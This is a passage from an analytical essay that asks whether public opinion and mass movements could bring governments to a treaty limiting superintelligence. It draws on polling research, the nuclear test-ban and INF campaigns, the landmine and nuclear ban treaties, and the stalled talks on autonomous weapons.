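This favours the people who want to persuade governments from within. An AI company that asks for limits, or a group of respected scientists, would probably influence them more than a poll would. It also gives some support to PauseAI, because unions had more influence than the public despite representing far fewer people. But business is divided over AI, and the firms that gain most from rapid development will argue against a treaty.

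Jacobs and Page's method has limits. Officials and executives often have similar backgrounds and read the same reports, so they may agree without either influencing the other. The surveys recorded what officials said they wanted rather than what they did. A government may also avoid a policy because voters would hate it, and this influence is hard to see in a survey because officials never propose the policy.

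Experiments have since found more public influence. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* (2020), Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo presented members of the Israeli parliament with an imaginary security crisis and randomly varied what they told each member about public opinion. Members were more willing to use military force when they read that the public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied public opinion. Because of the random assignment, shared backgrounds cannot explain the difference.

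The researchers also had citizens in Israel and the United States choose between imaginary parties or candidates whose policies and personal qualities varied at random. Security policy influenced these choices about as much as economic policy did. Voters can therefore affect foreign policy by choosing who takes office, as well as by pressuring those already there.

Both findings may be right. Jacobs and Page averaged over many questions, most of which voters were hardly following. Tomz and colleagues told politicians what the public thought about a possible war, which voters would certainly notice. A treaty on AI could resemble either case. Public opinion may matter a lot if voters are watching and politicians know it, but if AI is only one of eight issues that voters consider "very important", officials can listen to business and experts instead.

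### Where the chain is weakest

American evidence suggests that the second link, from public concern to political priority, is the weakest. Many people are worried, and legislators respond to constituents in at least some circumstances. But few voters mention AI unless asked about it, and those who do may be thinking of jobs or electricity bills. The third link, from political priority to a government's position, is less well understood. Jacobs and Page's results suggest that it is weak, while the experiment in Israel suggests that the public's priorities can influence a government's position once an issue is prominent.

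A lasting rise in the share of adults who tell Gallup that AI is the country's most important problem would be a better sign than another poll showing 60 or 70 per cent support for a ban, which would add little. If 5 per cent named AI, that would be about 60 people in a sample of 1,200, too many to explain by chance. The figure would have to stay there for perhaps six months, including some without a major incident, to show more than the temporary alarm in the second stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle. Gallup would also need to count AI separately and ask people what worries them about it, because only some of those worries are reasons for a treaty.

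Researchers could measure what voters would give up by adding a position on superintelligence to a candidate experiment like that of Tomz and colleagues. If people still preferred a candidate who supported a treaty when they disagreed with that candidate about taxes or immigration, the issue would win votes. Punchbowl News could repeat its question to congressional staff to show whether politicians had noticed voters' concern. If far more than 6 per cent placed AI among voters' top three issues, public pressure would be reaching Congress, though the question would have to separate AI from data centres.

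The most direct test would apply the design of Bergan's experiments to the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence. Campaigners would ask constituents to write to a randomly chosen half of the 435 members of the House, and researchers would count how many in each half became co-sponsors. If one member in ten would have co-sponsored the bill without the letters, the letters would have to raise that share by about eight percentage points for the experiment to detect the effect reliably. The experiment would detect an effect as large as the one in Michigan but could miss a smaller one.

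## Whether mass movements moved nuclear rivals to agree

Letters from constituents may change a legislator's vote, but a treaty on superintelligence would also need the consent of a rival power whose leaders do not answer to those constituents. On at least two occasions, mass movements pressed hostile nuclear powers to reach an agreement and the governments eventually signed one. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the movements deserve.

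### Fallout and the demand for a test ban

At the end of February 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout made some 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life. It also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death. The National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958.

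Fallout gave people far from any test site a personal reason to object. Strontium-90 in fallout behaves like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones and teeth. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth, eventually gathering about 300,000. Their first results, from 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen in children born as testing increased. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised doubts. A government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths from cancer.

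Several organisations turned this worry into a demand. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists who wanted an international agreement to stop testing. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957, bought newspaper advertisements and set up local chapters. On 1 November 1961 Women Strike for Peace held protests in about 60 American cities, with 50,000 participants by the organisers' count. Contaminated milk was an everyday harm that, unlike noise from a data centre, no government could remove alone, because fallout crosses borders.

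Records of private meetings show that the pressure worried senior American officials. In May 1954 President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In April 1958, a month after the Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests, John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, warned that continued testing could isolate the United States morally and cost it allies such as Japan and Britain. Neither man was speaking to voters, so these remarks are better evidence of their concerns than a speech would be. Both were worried about America's reputation abroad, which the Soviet Union was also trying to damage.

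In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two nuclear powers did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. Public concern had helped produce a government position and a negotiation between the decisive states less than five years after the Bravo test, but the negotiation took almost five more years.

### Why the treaty left out underground tests

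Campaigners wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the main obstacle was inspection. An atmospheric test scatters radioactive debris that other countries can sample, but an underground test may produce only a seismic signal, which can look like a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some doubtful signals.

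In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20 visits a year on Soviet territory. That was a fifth of the unidentified signals it expected there, which implies about 100 signals. Suppose that the Soviet Union carried out ten secret tests in a year and inspectors chose their sites at random. With 20 visits, the chance of inspecting at least one secret test would be about

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89,

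and with five visits it would be about

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

Inspectors could have used instruments and intelligence reports to choose where to go, rather than choosing at random, so even a few visits might have deterred cheating. President Kennedy's administration lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections, and he was willing to consider six or even five. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suggested two or three. The lowest number Kennedy would consider was two more than the highest Khrushchev suggested, so in Putnam's two-level game their win-sets did not overlap.

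Public pressure did little to close this gap. Conservative senators insisted on a foolproof system, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing. Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies, and he later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. American officials had also overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred there, which made cheating seem easier to hide. Because their work was so secret, campaigners could not challenge the figures, and it took years for anyone to find the error.

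The LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a declassified American history, likewise attributes the failure to agree on a complete ban in 1963 to the dispute over verification. Once the negotiators left out underground tests, they no longer needed inspectors. A ban on the other tests would still stop most of the fallout that had frightened the public, and the armed forces could continue to develop weapons.

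### What changed in 1963

This compromise was several years old by 1963. John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, had suggested it in January 1959, and Dulles had rejected it because the Soviet Union could then leave the talks and blame the Americans. Eisenhower offered a version of it that April, and the United States raised the idea again in 1961 and 1962. According to the National Security Archive, Khrushchev dismissed a limited ban until the late spring of 1963.

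Western protest therefore cannot explain the treaty's timing. Campaigners had been pressing hard for six years, and an offer much like the final treaty had been available for four, but the Soviet Union had not accepted it.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both more interested in an agreement. Khrushchev had also fallen out with China. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, believed Khrushchev wanted a test ban partly to isolate the Chinese, who were preparing their first nuclear test. Kennedy, who warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, hoped a treaty would put pressure on China in particular.

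In a speech at American University on 10 June, Kennedy called for calmer relations with the Soviet Union and a new effort to ban tests. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed a text before the end of the month.

One campaigner, the magazine editor and SANE co-founder Norman Cousins, did help bring Kennedy and Khrushchev together. He carried messages between them in the months before the speech and urged Kennedy to make a fresh appeal for peace. But his influence came from his access to both leaders, much like that of the Pugwash scientists who discussed missile defence.

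The movement probably mattered more for ratification. Opposition from the Joint Chiefs would have defeated the treaty in the Senate. The Office of the Historian's *August 1963* records that they supported it only after the White House had met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. Harris polls found that approval rose from about half of Americans in July to about four in five in September, after the White House and campaigners had promoted the treaty. On 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. Years of campaigning had prepared the public for a ban, but some of the support came only after the agreement was signed.

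### Testing and the movement after the treaty

The three governments that signed in Moscow stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join and carried out 50 and 23 atmospheric tests respectively over the next 17 years. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The United States conducted about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, and all the later tests were underground. Richard Rhodes, a historian of nuclear weapons cited by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the higher cost of underground tests helped slow the spread of the bomb to other countries.

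Even the limited ban had compliance problems. It prohibits underground explosions that send radioactive debris across a border, yet some American and Soviet tests leaked radioactive gas that travelled abroad. According to National Security Archive (2013), the two governments had an understanding that spared them both public criticism.

With the fallout largely gone, the public lost interest. In polls cited by the historian Paul Boyer, the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1964. Many activists turned to opposing the Vietnam War. Governments did not agree a complete test ban until 1996, after the Cold War had ended, and it has never entered into force. The United States and China are among the countries that have signed but not ratified it.

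An AI treaty could have a similar effect. If governments agreed to stop AI agents from breaking into computer networks, the harm that alarmed people in 2026, voters might think the problem was solved while companies continued to develop superintelligence behind better security. ControlAI's fear of half-measures thus has a precedent in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, although that treaty did protect people from fallout.

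### The nuclear freeze

In 1979, American peace groups were asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. In April 1980, peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes her four-year plan for campaigners to win over peace groups first, then large organisations and the wider public, and finally make the freeze an election issue.

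The campaign moved faster than planned. In November 1980, voters in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts backed a freeze. By the time of the New York rally in June 1982, the campaign was active in three-quarters of congressional districts. That autumn the proposal was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. About a third of the American electorate had a chance to vote on it. In 1983 polls, an average of 72 per cent were in favour and 20 per cent against.

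Claudia Kemper, a contributor to *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), notes that people supported a freeze only if both countries took part, each could check on the other, and their arsenals were about equal. More than 80 per cent of Americans distrusted the Soviet Union, but people could support the campaign's demand without trusting the other side. Similar conditions would be a problem for an AI treaty, since checking on a rival's training runs is hard and the United States is ahead of China.

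Politicians took the freeze seriously. In 1982 the Federation of American Scientists thought the movement might punish its opponents in elections, as the anti-abortion movement did. Robert McFarlane, later Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, led a group of officials who worked against the freeze. He told Wittner that it had seemed a potentially serious threat in the 1984 election. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in spring 1983, but the Senate defeated a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. Although polls had shown 72 per cent support for the freeze, it did not decide enough votes to change the result.

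Reagan changed how he talked about nuclear war. Two senators announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, and on 17 April Reagan said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The short interval suggests that he was responding to the freeze campaign, although in November he still claimed that foreign agents had helped to start it. In a speech on 16 January 1984 he went further and appealed to Soviet leaders for cooperation. By then new American missiles had reached Europe, a NATO exercise had alarmed Moscow, and his re-election campaign was about to begin, so the date of the speech alone cannot establish which of these mattered most.

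### Missiles in Europe and the zero option

The INF Treaty grew out of a separate dispute. In 1979 NATO decided to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe, 108 of them Pershing IIs and the rest cruise missiles, unless talks removed the threat from the Soviet Union's new SS-20 missiles. Millions of Europeans protested. The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, an article from the time, says their opposition forced the United States to begin talks early, in November 1981.

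On 18 November 1981, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its planned missile deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles. History News Network reports that he timed the speech for a European audience. That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official, laughed as he told the peace activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from protesters' banners. The West German government had also been pushing for such an offer, but the administration adopted the protesters' demand at least partly to weaken the protests.

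The demonstrations against the missiles in autumn 1983 were among the largest in Europe since the Second World War, but they did not stop the deployment. The West German parliament voted on 22 November to go ahead with it, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks the next day.

The zero option lasted longer than the protests. By 1987 the British, French and West German leaders had doubts about it, because they feared that removing the missiles would weaken the American commitment to defend Europe. In February the British foreign secretary told his West German counterpart that he had reservations, but that NATO could not reject the zero option while its 1979 decision stood. In August the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, gave up 72 older Pershing missiles that the Soviet Union wanted included. His allies had pressed him to, and opinion at home was overwhelmingly anti-nuclear.

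This is the clearest sign of the European movement's influence. To answer its critics, NATO had made a public offer that its leaders later found too embarrassing to withdraw.

### Why Soviet leaders agreed

Wittner argues that the movement pushed Reagan towards talks and also influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985 and often met Western campaigners. David Cortright, who ran SANE in the 1980s, sees the zero option as an attempt to take over the movement's demands. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest helped bring American governments to the negotiating table.

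Other historians give more weight to Reagan, to NATO's missiles or to Gorbachev. In Gassert and colleagues' book, Beth Fischer argues that Reagan had always hated nuclear weapons and built up American forces to make deep cuts possible. The dates suggest that no single explanation is enough.

| Explanation | What it would predict by itself | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Western protest | Concessions when the protests peaked in 1983 | NATO began deployment and the talks collapsed |
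| Reagan's own views | A deal soon after his 1981 proposal | No deal for six years |
| NATO's missiles | Soviet acceptance of zero soon after they arrived | More than three years without agreement |
| Gorbachev | A deal soon after he took office in 1985 | Nearly two years of tying the missiles to other issues |

Until early 1987, Gorbachev would give up his missiles only as part of a larger package that included limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Reykjavik summit failed over SDI in October 1986. Soviet experts then persuaded Gorbachev that the shield would not work for the foreseeable future, so he had less reason to insist on limits.

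The most revealing documents date from 25 and 26 February 1987. On the first day Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, recommended a separate deal on the missiles. He had two main reasons, according to National Security Archive (2019). First, Reagan was politically weak after the Iran-Contra affair, in which his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran, and only a major Soviet offer could produce an agreement before he left office. Second, the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, which would damage its image in Europe unless it announced something popular. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed the next day, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze repeated the argument about European opinion.

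These records show that European opinion influenced a decision Soviet leaders made in secret. They are better evidence than Gorbachev's 1988 remark to an American newspaper that his ideas had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups, since he was trying to win over Western readers. But Yakovlev was concerned about the Soviet Union's image in Europe, which is quite different from Wittner's account of a leader converted by the movement.

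The missiles also gave Soviet leaders a military reason to agree. A Pershing II could hit Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes, and the Soviet Union had no defence against it. While preparing for Reykjavik, Gorbachev compared the missiles to a gun at his country's temple. The Soviet armed forces supported the treaty largely because they feared them too. This complicates the case for the movement's influence, because if the protesters had kept the missiles out of Europe, Soviet leaders would have had less to gain from a deal.

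Gorbachev still made concessions that his predecessors had not. He also gave up shorter-range missiles and offered more thorough inspections than the Americans were ready for. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

### What the movements contributed

The best-supported claim, which is close to Knopf's, is that protest helped bring the American government into talks in 1958 and again in 1981, and made refusing an agreement embarrassing. Protest had much less control over the terms. Campaigners asked for an end to all tests but got an end only to those above ground. The freeze campaign asked both countries to stop making nuclear weapons, but the INF Treaty removed 3 to 4 per cent of existing arsenals and let both countries keep the warheads from the missiles they destroyed.

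Western movements also could not make the Soviet Union agree. At most, they could make agreement more attractive to Soviet leaders who cared about their reputation in Europe. Chinese leaders might care about public opinion in countries where they want allies or customers, which would give campaigns in middle powers some influence on Beijing. But nobody has shown that Chinese leaders care enough about it to limit their AI industry.

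Both campaigns were also slow. More than nine years passed between Bravo and the test ban, and more than seven and a half between Forsberg's call and the INF Treaty. At that pace, the alarm of September 2026 would lead to a treaty between 2034 and 2036, which is probably too late if the forecasts that Scher and colleagues cite are right. Governments can move faster once their leaders want to, as the Moscow negotiators did in July 1963.

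### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The last INF missiles were due to be destroyed by the end of May 1991, under inspections far stricter than those Khrushchev had refused. In 2014 the United States began publicly accusing Russia of developing a missile the treaty prohibited. The treaty also left China free to build such missiles, which made both countries less willing to stay bound. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice. By then the movement that had filled European streets in 1983 was no longer there to defend it, and Gassert and colleagues remark on how few Europeans seemed worried.

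New START, the last agreement limiting long-range American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, but Trump ignored the offer and said that any new treaty should include China, which refused to take part. American and Russian officials met in Geneva later that month, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), and Russia wanted any new treaty to take account of British and French weapons too.

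On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons as a group for the first time, at an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated the sentence about nuclear war that Reagan had first used under pressure from the freeze campaign. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "woefully insufficient". In December there were still no treaty negotiations.

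## Whether treaties bind the powers that stay outside them

The treaties of 1963 and 1987 were agreements between the countries that had the weapons. Since the 1990s, campaigners have also tried humanitarian disarmament, in which smaller states ban a weapon by treaty because of the harm it does to people, even if the leading military powers refuse to join. The campaigners expect the treaty to make the weapon so disreputable that countries outside it will use it less too. If that works, willing states could start an AI treaty without waiting for the United States and China.

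Campaigns of this kind led to a ban on antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and a ban on nuclear weapons in 2017. Another has sought a treaty since 2013 on autonomous weapons, the closest of the three subjects to advanced AI.

### The Ottawa process

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after the war has ended. In the early 1990s most armed forces regarded mines as ordinary defensive weapons. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and more than a thousand others later joined. Its members published figures from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs, and publicised studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars.

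Governments first took up landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In May 1996 they agreed only to restrict mines, and still allowed many designed to deactivate themselves.

Consensus is hard to reach even without a determined opponent. If each of the convention's present 128 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be

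0.99^128 ≈ 0.28.

In practice a few military powers raise most of the objections, because they would have to give up the most.

In October 1996, Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa for governments sympathetic to a ban on anti-personnel mines. At the end, Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy asked them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. In the talks that followed, only states that openly supported a ban had full voting rights, and they could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote if they failed to reach consensus. The United States joined the final round and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The other governments refused, and it did not sign. Russia and China also stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which entered into force in March 1999.

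These rules prevented opponents from weakening the treaty but left it without the countries that had the largest stockpiles. Campaigners accepted this because they expected the ban to influence those countries anyway.

### What members and non-members did with mines

The Mine Ban Treaty had 162 members in November 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Together, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 32 have cleared every minefield they knew of. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch now lists 15 non-members that make them or keep the option of doing so, and only five of those appear to be producing or developing them.

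Governments inside the treaty also use mines less often. In the latest reporting period, at least four of the 35 or so states outside it (Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia) used them, or about 11 per cent. Ukraine is the only one of the 162 members confirmed to have used them, or 0.6 per cent. There were also unconfirmed reports of new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both members, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

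This comparison probably exaggerates the treaty's effect, because governments that wanted to use mines had a good reason not to join. Studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have the same problem. But some members of the mine treaty have given up mines when they had a use for them. Colombia destroyed its stockpile in 2004 while it was still fighting guerrillas who laid mines, and Lebanon recently joined in the middle of a conflict.

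Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013. They have since risen, and in 2025 mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people, or about 19 a day. Myanmar and Syria, which are both outside the treaty, accounted for half of them:

(1,891 + 1,602) ÷ 6,929 ≈ 0.50.

Afghanistan had almost 500 casualties, the most of any treaty member. These figures are a poor measure of whether governments obey the ban, because they include casualties from unexploded shells and from homemade mines laid by armed groups. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half, mainly because people were returning to land that was already dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026).

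The political scientist Adam Bower has argued that the treaty banning antipersonnel mines puts social pressure even on states that never joined it. The United States is the best case for this, since it went for decades without using the mines widely. But it last used them widely in the 1991 Gulf War and stopped exporting them in 1992, so its restraint began before the treaty existed.

Social pressure may have helped that restraint last, but a president can abandon a policy much more easily than a treaty. In 2014, Barack Obama limited American use of mines to Korea. Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Biden then sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, although Ukraine belonged to the treaty. The Trump administration reversed the limits again in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties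 Surge*.

The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, had similar results. Norway took the issue out of the CCW after talks there failed, and 94 states signed a treaty in December 2008, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty may still have affected American industry, since the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs stopped making them in 2016 and cited the political climate as one reason. But in 2023 the United States sent cluster shells from its stockpile to Ukraine.

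### The first withdrawals from the mine ban

No country left the Mine Ban Treaty until Russia's neighbours began to do so in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. All five cited the security situation in their region. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that more than 100 Nobel laureates and at least 22 member states expressed concern and that 80,000 Europeans signed a petition, but none of the five governments reversed its decision.

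Poland wants to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and its officials have talked of exporting some to allies. Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Together that is

16 million ÷ 55 million ≈ 0.29,

or more than a quarter of the number that treaty members have destroyed.

Here a country outside the treaty changed the behaviour of its members, the reverse of what the treaty was supposed to do. Russia never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Its neighbours concluded that mines might slow a Russian attack on them. The campaign had won its ban partly by showing that mines were of little military use, and these governments no longer believed that.

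Ukraine could not lawfully leave the treaty, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the country is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty does not permit this either, and several states objected. Ukraine has since bought, made and used mines, including some that it drops from drones.

Only about 3 per cent of members have withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty, so it is hardly collapsing. Most of its members do not border a country that has recently invaded a neighbour. But an AI treaty would restrict a technology that many governments expect to decide their security, and any of them could claim that a rival developing it outside the treaty threatened them. Scher and colleagues try to discourage withdrawal by requiring a departing state to disable its large chip clusters, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty required only six months' notice.

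### The nuclear ban treaty and the theory of stigma

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) applied the same approach to nuclear weapons, calling for a ban because of what nuclear explosions do to people. Biological and chemical weapons were already illegal, and the campaign wanted nuclear weapons to be illegal too. It expected the stigma to put indirect pressure on the nuclear powers. Banks might refuse to lend to companies that made the weapons, and voters in allied countries might object to hosting them.

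In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it. The treaty bans members from possessing nuclear weapons, threatening to use them, allowing them on their territory, or helping anyone else do these things, so a country that hosts American nuclear weapons would have to have them removed if it joined.

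The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has gained members slowly since it entered into force in January 2021. It had 69 members in November 2023, according to the UN's *Second Meeting of State Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), and 75 three years later. At two new members a year, it would take more than 40 years to match the Mine Ban Treaty's membership.

None of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and all nine stayed away from its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the members agreed on a UN programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help. They put off setting up a trust fund for victims.

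Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even though they were absent. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had widened its compensation law that week. Parke said both governments knew the conference would discuss victims. The timing fits her claim but does not show that either government acted because of the conference. Both measures also deal with past tests and do not limit the two countries' current weapons.

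The evidence on the weapons themselves is discouraging. The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the president of the UN General Assembly expects the number to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The ban treaty is only five years old, so its supporters can argue that stigma needs more time. But talks that include the nuclear powers have not done better lately. The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which five of them belong, ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*.

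Some investors have responded as ICAN hoped. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its shares in companies that help make nuclear weapons, citing changing social attitudes, including abroad. The Netherlands had voted against the treaty six months earlier, so stigma can evidently affect institutions whose governments reject a ban. But governments pay for nuclear weapons out of taxes, and the manufacturers can sell their shares to investors who don't object.

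Public opinion has had even less visible effect on policy. In a survey experiment by the political scientists Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog, about three-quarters of Japanese respondents wanted their country to join the treaty. Japan, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, has not joined. As with AI in the United States, the issue may decide few people's votes even when polls show wide support.

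Nuclear powers can also accept the substance of a rule while rejecting a text others wrote. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that AI should not decide on the use of nuclear weapons. A year later the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems until all nuclear weapons are eliminated. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

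### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Once a person switches it on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. A drone that a soldier steers to its target is therefore not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

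The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013, and governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons the following year. By 2021 most states were calling for new law, but the convention's review conference that year again failed to open negotiations. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, compared this to the situations that had led to the landmine and cluster-munition treaties.

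In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. A month later the CCW's members told their group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument" by consensus and "without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025), which left open whether the result would be binding. The group would meet for ten days a year and report to the next review conference, in November 2026, which allowed 30 days of meetings before Guterres's deadline. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that the convention had committed itself to three years of low ambition.

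The campaign did much better in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons with 152 votes in favour, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). A year later the vote was 166 to 3, and in December 2025 it was 164 to 6. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one without giving anything up.

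Support fell as the commitment became more demanding. In autumn 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for an agreement. About 100 asked for binding rules at the review conference, and 76 had said by September that they were ready to move to negotiations. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed opening negotiations. The counts come from different bodies, and a country could support the proposal without putting its name to it. Still, the pattern resembles ControlAI's experience with British lawmakers, many of whom signed a statement but few of whom went further.

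The group of experts agreed on a text in early September. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates had removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

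The review conference ended on 21 November after an overnight argument over a few words. Its members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. The experts may recommend that it be binding, so Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, could say that a binding instrument was still possible. But Russia can still block that recommendation, and Guterres's deadline has passed.

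Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia led the resistance with delaying tactics from the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The American delegation sought wording everyone could accept, but it also avoided committing to a binding protocol. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. China said it supported a new protocol or was open to one. Several democracies that also develop these weapons would not have signed a binding text that week, which campaigners overlook when they blame Russia alone.

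The convention does not require consensus; its members follow the rule by tradition. Of the 76 states ready to negotiate, 70 belonged to the convention, a majority of its 128 members. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed out that states had a procedural option if they could not agree. The majority could have won a vote to start negotiations, but Russia could still have stayed out of the resulting treaty, because a CCW protocol binds only states that separately consent to it.

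Supporters of a ban could also negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada did in 1996. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the conference that countries can agree on a treaty in 15 months, and rejected an American suggestion of spending five years on a mandate. The Ottawa process did take 14 months, but Canada already had an emerging consensus behind it, and no country has yet taken the same leading role on autonomous weapons.

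### Why the landmine strategy transfers poorly

The landmine campaign relied heavily on a rule of war that requires soldiers to distinguish between fighters and civilians. A mine cannot do this, so campaigners could call it unlawful by its nature. Many opponents of autonomous weapons make the same argument. In Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*,

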